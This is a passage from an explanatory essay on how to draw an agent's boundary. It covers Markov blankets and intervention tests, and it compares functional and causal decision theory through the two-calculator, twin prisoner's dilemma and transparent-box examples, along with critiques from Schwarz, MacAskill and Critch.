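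*From Prediction to Self* (2026) tests whether a small neural system depends on its own actions. In the control condition, noise with the same mean, variance and autocorrelation (the similarity between successive values) replaces the real actions, which breaks the link from internal state to action. A second test hides the action from the part of the system that predicts its observations, though the action still affects them. If predictions get worse, the system was using information about its own actions. As in the other two proposals, the experimenters specify in advance which signal is the action.

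### Could blankets and interventions work together?

An experimenter could search for blankets to find candidate boundaries, then test them with interventions. Dalcy's plan to look for boundaries with a causal model is a step towards this. The experimenter could first hold a candidate's sensory states fixed and change the outside, which would reveal any outside influence that bypasses those states. They could then change the effects of the candidate's actions and see whether its behaviour adapts.

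Kenton and colleagues' arrows between mechanisms are compatible with a Markov blanket. When the graph is unrolled over time, the arrow from the cheese's location to the mouse's decision rule becomes a longer path through what the mouse experienced on earlier trials, so all of the influence can pass through the mouse's senses.

This suggests a way to locate the adaptation. Suppose we change the effects of a system's actions but feed its senses the same signals as before. The mouse will not adapt, because it can't tell that anything has changed. The thermostat's behaviour may still change, because an engineer can rewire it regardless of what its sensor reads. So the mouse's adaptation happens behind its own blanket, while the thermostat's happens elsewhere.

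Even this combined test wouldn't pick out a single boundary. A boundary around the mouse and its cage would also contain the adaptation, and so might one around only the parts of the brain that learn. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* suggests that future work should check whether a result holds across many plausible boundaries. That would show which findings don't depend on the experimenter's choice of boundary, but someone would still have to decide which boundaries were plausible.

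## Can two copies of one computation be a single agent?

The agent that included a thermostat and its engineers was spread over several places, but physical causes connected its parts. An argument from decision theory, the study of rational choice, suggests that two bodies could share one decision even if neither affects the other. The argument starts from an apparent failure of the causal Markov condition that does not come from an omitted physical cause or entangled particles.

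### Two calculators

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both set to multiply 678 by 987. They will display their answers at the same moment, so no signal can pass between them. Someone has inspected both machines, transistor by transistor, and knows that they work. She hasn't done the multiplication, but a trustworthy source has told her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168.

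She gives each number a probability of 0.5 on each calculator. If the displays were independent given what she knows, the probability that both show 669,186 would be 0.25, but she puts it at 0.5 because she expects the calculators to agree. So she might pay $1 for a bet that wins $10 if the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186, and $1 for a similar bet that the one on Neptune shows 669,168. But she wouldn't pay ten cents for a bet that wins $100 only if both happen.

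Each calculator's internal state is the direct cause of its display, and neither display affects the other. The causal Markov condition therefore implies that the displays are independent given the two states. Yet this person knows both states completely, and one display still gives her a full bit of information about the other. Adding the factory that made both calculators to the graph wouldn't resolve this conflict, because the factory affects the displays only through the states she has already inspected.

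Yudkowsky contrasts this with an ordinary common cause. Suppose somebody rolls a die and sends the result in sealed envelopes to both places, where a helper adds it to the roll of a second die. If the total in Mongolia is 10, the envelope must contain at least a 4, so the total on Neptune is at least 5. The totals are correlated, but they become independent for anyone who has read the number in the envelope. The calculators' answers stay correlated for someone who has looked inside the calculators but can't do the sum.

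His remedy is to add a node for the result of the computation:

Mongolian state → Mongolian display ← result → Neptunian display ← Neptunian state.

Given the result and the two states, the displays are independent again. Suppose each calculator has a 1% chance of showing the wrong one of the two numbers, for example because of stray radiation, and these errors are independent. One display then provides 0.86 bits about the other before the person knows the result, and none afterward. In Yudkowsky's account, the node represents her uncertainty, which follows the same rules as uncertainty about a cause. He does not claim that an abstract multiplication exists somewhere and acts on the calculators.

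### From a result to a decision

Yudkowsky then replaces the calculators with Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. At seven o'clock somebody copies Andy, and a predictor runs the copy to find out what Andy will choose at eight. An observer who knows Andy's complete state at seven, but can't work out what he will do, still expects the two choices to match. She therefore needs a node for the result of Andy's decision process, with arrows to both choices.

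The further claim about agency is that Andy should choose as if he were setting this node's value, not just moving one body. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* extends this to every place the computation runs, including simulations of it.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) keeps this step in a later theory and applies it to a prisoner's dilemma. An agent and her exact psychological twin are in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect.

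| Agent | Twin | Agent receives | Twin receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| cooperates | defects | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| defects | cooperates | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| defects | defects | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The causal graph, with a node for the result of their shared decision process, is

agent's brain → agent's act ← result → twin's act ← twin's brain.

Causal decision theory, one of the two standard theories, evaluates an act by intervening on it. This cuts the arrow from the result to the agent's act, so the twin cooperates with some fixed probability p whatever the agent does. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and defecting is worth $1,000 more. The agent therefore defects. Her twin reasons the same way, so each receives $1,000.

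Functional decision theory intervenes on the result instead. Setting it to "cooperate" makes both cooperate and receive $1,000,000 each, while setting it to "defect" leaves each with $1,000. An agent who follows this theory therefore cooperates. Both theories use Pearl's do operator and differ only in the node they apply it to.

In this graph, the surface of the agent's body is not a Markov blanket. If we count her brain and act as the inside, the blanket includes the computation's result, which is a parent of her act but has no location. If we count the result as inside too, because it settles the decision, the blanket includes the twin's act, which is a child of the result, and the twin's brain, which is another parent of that act.

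In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch describes such an agent as drawing its boundary around everything that runs the same function and regarding all of it as "itself". Yudkowsky and Soares still distinguish an agent from her twin. The two share a decision, but each has her own interests, and the agent cooperates because doing so makes *her* richer.

The unit that makes a decision can also be smaller than a person. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, one transparent box contains $1,000 and a second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has filled the second box only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent sees that the second box is full. Under causal decision theory, the agent should take both boxes, since the money is already there.

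Functional decision theory gives her a separate node for each thing she might see. She intervenes on the result of her decision process *given a full box*, which the predictor has also worked out. Her expected payoff is about $990,000 if that result is to take one box and about $11,000 if it is to take both, because the predictor would then probably have left the second box empty. She therefore takes one box. In this formulation, each decision is tied to a single observation, so if she saw an empty box, she would be setting a different node. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a response to every possible observation at once, but say that this makes no difference to their examples.

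### Which intervention is a decision?

Someone could accept the extra node without accepting that it makes the two copies a single agent. Yudkowsky separates the two claims, noting that people can use his diagrams to calculate probabilities without adopting his rule for choosing.

Yudkowsky's argument for the rule involves Bob, who follows causal decision theory. Bob watches a thousand games in which a predictor fills a box only if she predicts that the player will take that box alone. She is always right, so Bob learns to infer the contents of the box from each player's choice. On his own turn, he deletes the causes of his choice from the graph and treats the contents as unrelated to it. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should need a different graph just because he is now the player.

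Bob can reply that he is right to delete those causes because a decision is an intervention. If an outside force unknown to the predictor pressed the one-box button for him, the box would be empty, as his graph implies. But an outside force acts on only one body, whereas the predictor has already examined the process that produces Bob's choice. The calculator example can't settle whether a decision is more like the outside force or that process, because nobody has to decide what 678 times 987 should be. The case for the wider unit therefore depends on a further claim about what it means to choose.

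### Is the failure in the world?

Someone who had already done the multiplication would know what both displays would show, apart from errors. She would learn nothing about one display from the other, so the causal Markov condition would hold. The case is therefore not a counterexample to Pearl and Verma's theorem, which assumes that whoever uses the graph can work out what each mechanism produces.

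Repeated trials wouldn't reveal a failure of the causal Markov condition either. Two working calculators that repeat the same multiplication always show the same number, so there is no variation to correlate. If both are sent a new random multiplication each time, their displays correlate, but the numbers sent are an ordinary common cause that screens them off. The condition fails only in the beliefs of someone who knows the inputs but not the answer.

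Yudkowsky accepts this. He writes that a reasoner who knew every logical consequence of her beliefs would never be uncertain about a calculation, and he regards the node as a way to manage without that ability. This is a good reply for decisions, because an agent who is still deciding can't already have finished the computation. But it makes the boundary depend on the observer. Suppose the twin decides a moment before the agent does, and an observer knows the agent's complete state but can't work out what she will do. If he thinks both choices are equally likely, he learns one bit about the agent's next act from the twin's choice. Under Critch's definition, though, infiltration is zero if the agent is deterministic, because the definition uses the world's actual transition probabilities.

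Experimenters also can't manipulate the node. They can make the ice under a mouse more slippery, but they can't make 678 × 987 equal 669,168. Rewiring a calculator only changes which function it computes. When an agent asks what would happen if her decision process gave a different result, she is similarly supposing something that may be logically impossible. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles.

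Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory, compared with causal decision theory, is that there is no satisfactory theory of counterpossibles. Their formula works only if somebody supplies a graph showing what depends on the result, and they call finding such graphs perhaps the largest open problem in the subject. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* also concentrates on this difficulty. In defense of their theory, Yudkowsky and Soares say that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They also say their agents need to answer only narrow questions, such as how a particular predictor would respond.

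In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Schwarz objects that the theory doesn't explain how to calculate these outcomes. He suggests that the agent instead suppose she is the *kind of agent* who chooses a given act, which involves no contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They argued that she would also have to imagine every predictor responding as if her actual function had changed, which brings back the original problem. That seems less troubling if the predictor scanned her brain, since a different brain would have produced a different scan. It is more serious for twins with no physical connection, because supposing that one were different gives no reason to suppose the other would be.

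### Which computation is it?

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there is no real fact of the matter about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator identical to ours, except that it puts a minus sign in front of positive answers and leaves it off negative ones. The two calculators compute different things if the minus sign means the same in both places and the same thing if its meaning is reversed abroad, but nothing inside the machine determines which description is right.

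Anyone who knows the pattern can infer one display from the other, and both can be children of a single node, so this isn't a problem for prediction. But it makes it hard to say what belongs to the agent, because many things depend on a decision without making it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator shows. What she writes depends on the result, but she isn't doing the sum. To count the twin as part of the agent and leave out the scribe, we have to distinguish running a process from responding to it, and MacAskill objects that physics doesn't supply that distinction.

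The proof that any neural network can match any algorithm under a complicated enough translation gives him some support. Allowing only simple translations would exclude the most far-fetched matches, but it wouldn't help us choose between the two readings of the minus sign, because both are simple.

Near-copies are harder still. For Yudkowsky, a computation includes its inputs, so if Andy is in a green room and his copy is in a blue one, they are strictly running different computations. He argues that we can ignore the colour because it doesn't affect the choice. If Mary asks what would be best for Mary, and Norman asks what would be best for Norman, he treats their questions as the same computation once "I" replaces each name. When a predictor uses only an approximation of Andy, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction. He calls the reasoning behind this "somewhat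 ad-hoc", and doubts that graphs of this kind are suited to representing uncertainty about related mathematical facts. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) acknowledges that a full version of functional decision theory needs an account of "algorithmic similarity".

The twin case shows how much depends on such an account. Suppose the twin is an imperfect copy whose act matches the result of the agent's process with probability r. The agent's expected payoff is $1,000,000 × r for cooperating and $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × r for defecting, so cooperating is better whenever r is above 0.5005. At r = 0.9, cooperating is worth $900,000 and defecting is worth $101,000.

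But suppose two strangers make the same choice 90% of the time only because they grew up in the same town, and they decide by quite different processes. Functional decision theory treats this as a mere correlation, so the agent should defect. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. The agent may as well smoke, because her decision doesn't affect whether she has the lesion.

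People who learned to reason from the same teacher, or who share only some steps of an argument, fall between the near-copy and the stranger. As the similarity decreases, the advice switches at some point from cooperating to defecting. MacAskill objects that what is rational should not depend on such arbitrarily small changes. A defender can answer that causal decision theory also changes its advice when a small physical change adds or removes a causal link. That is true, but an experiment can often establish whether a physical link exists, whereas nobody has yet given a standard for when two processes are similar enough.

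Critch concludes that functional decision theory has moved the boundary problem from physical space to the space of possible algorithms. To decide whether two nearly identical algorithms are essentially the same, he argues, we still have to say what counts as each one's inputs, outputs, internals and externals. Andy's green wall is an example. The two rooms contain two deciding units if the colour is an input that matters, but only one if we can ignore it. A program's author has usually specified where the procedure stops and its input begins, but nobody has done this for a brain, so somebody would have to draw that line before working out how many bodies share its decisions.
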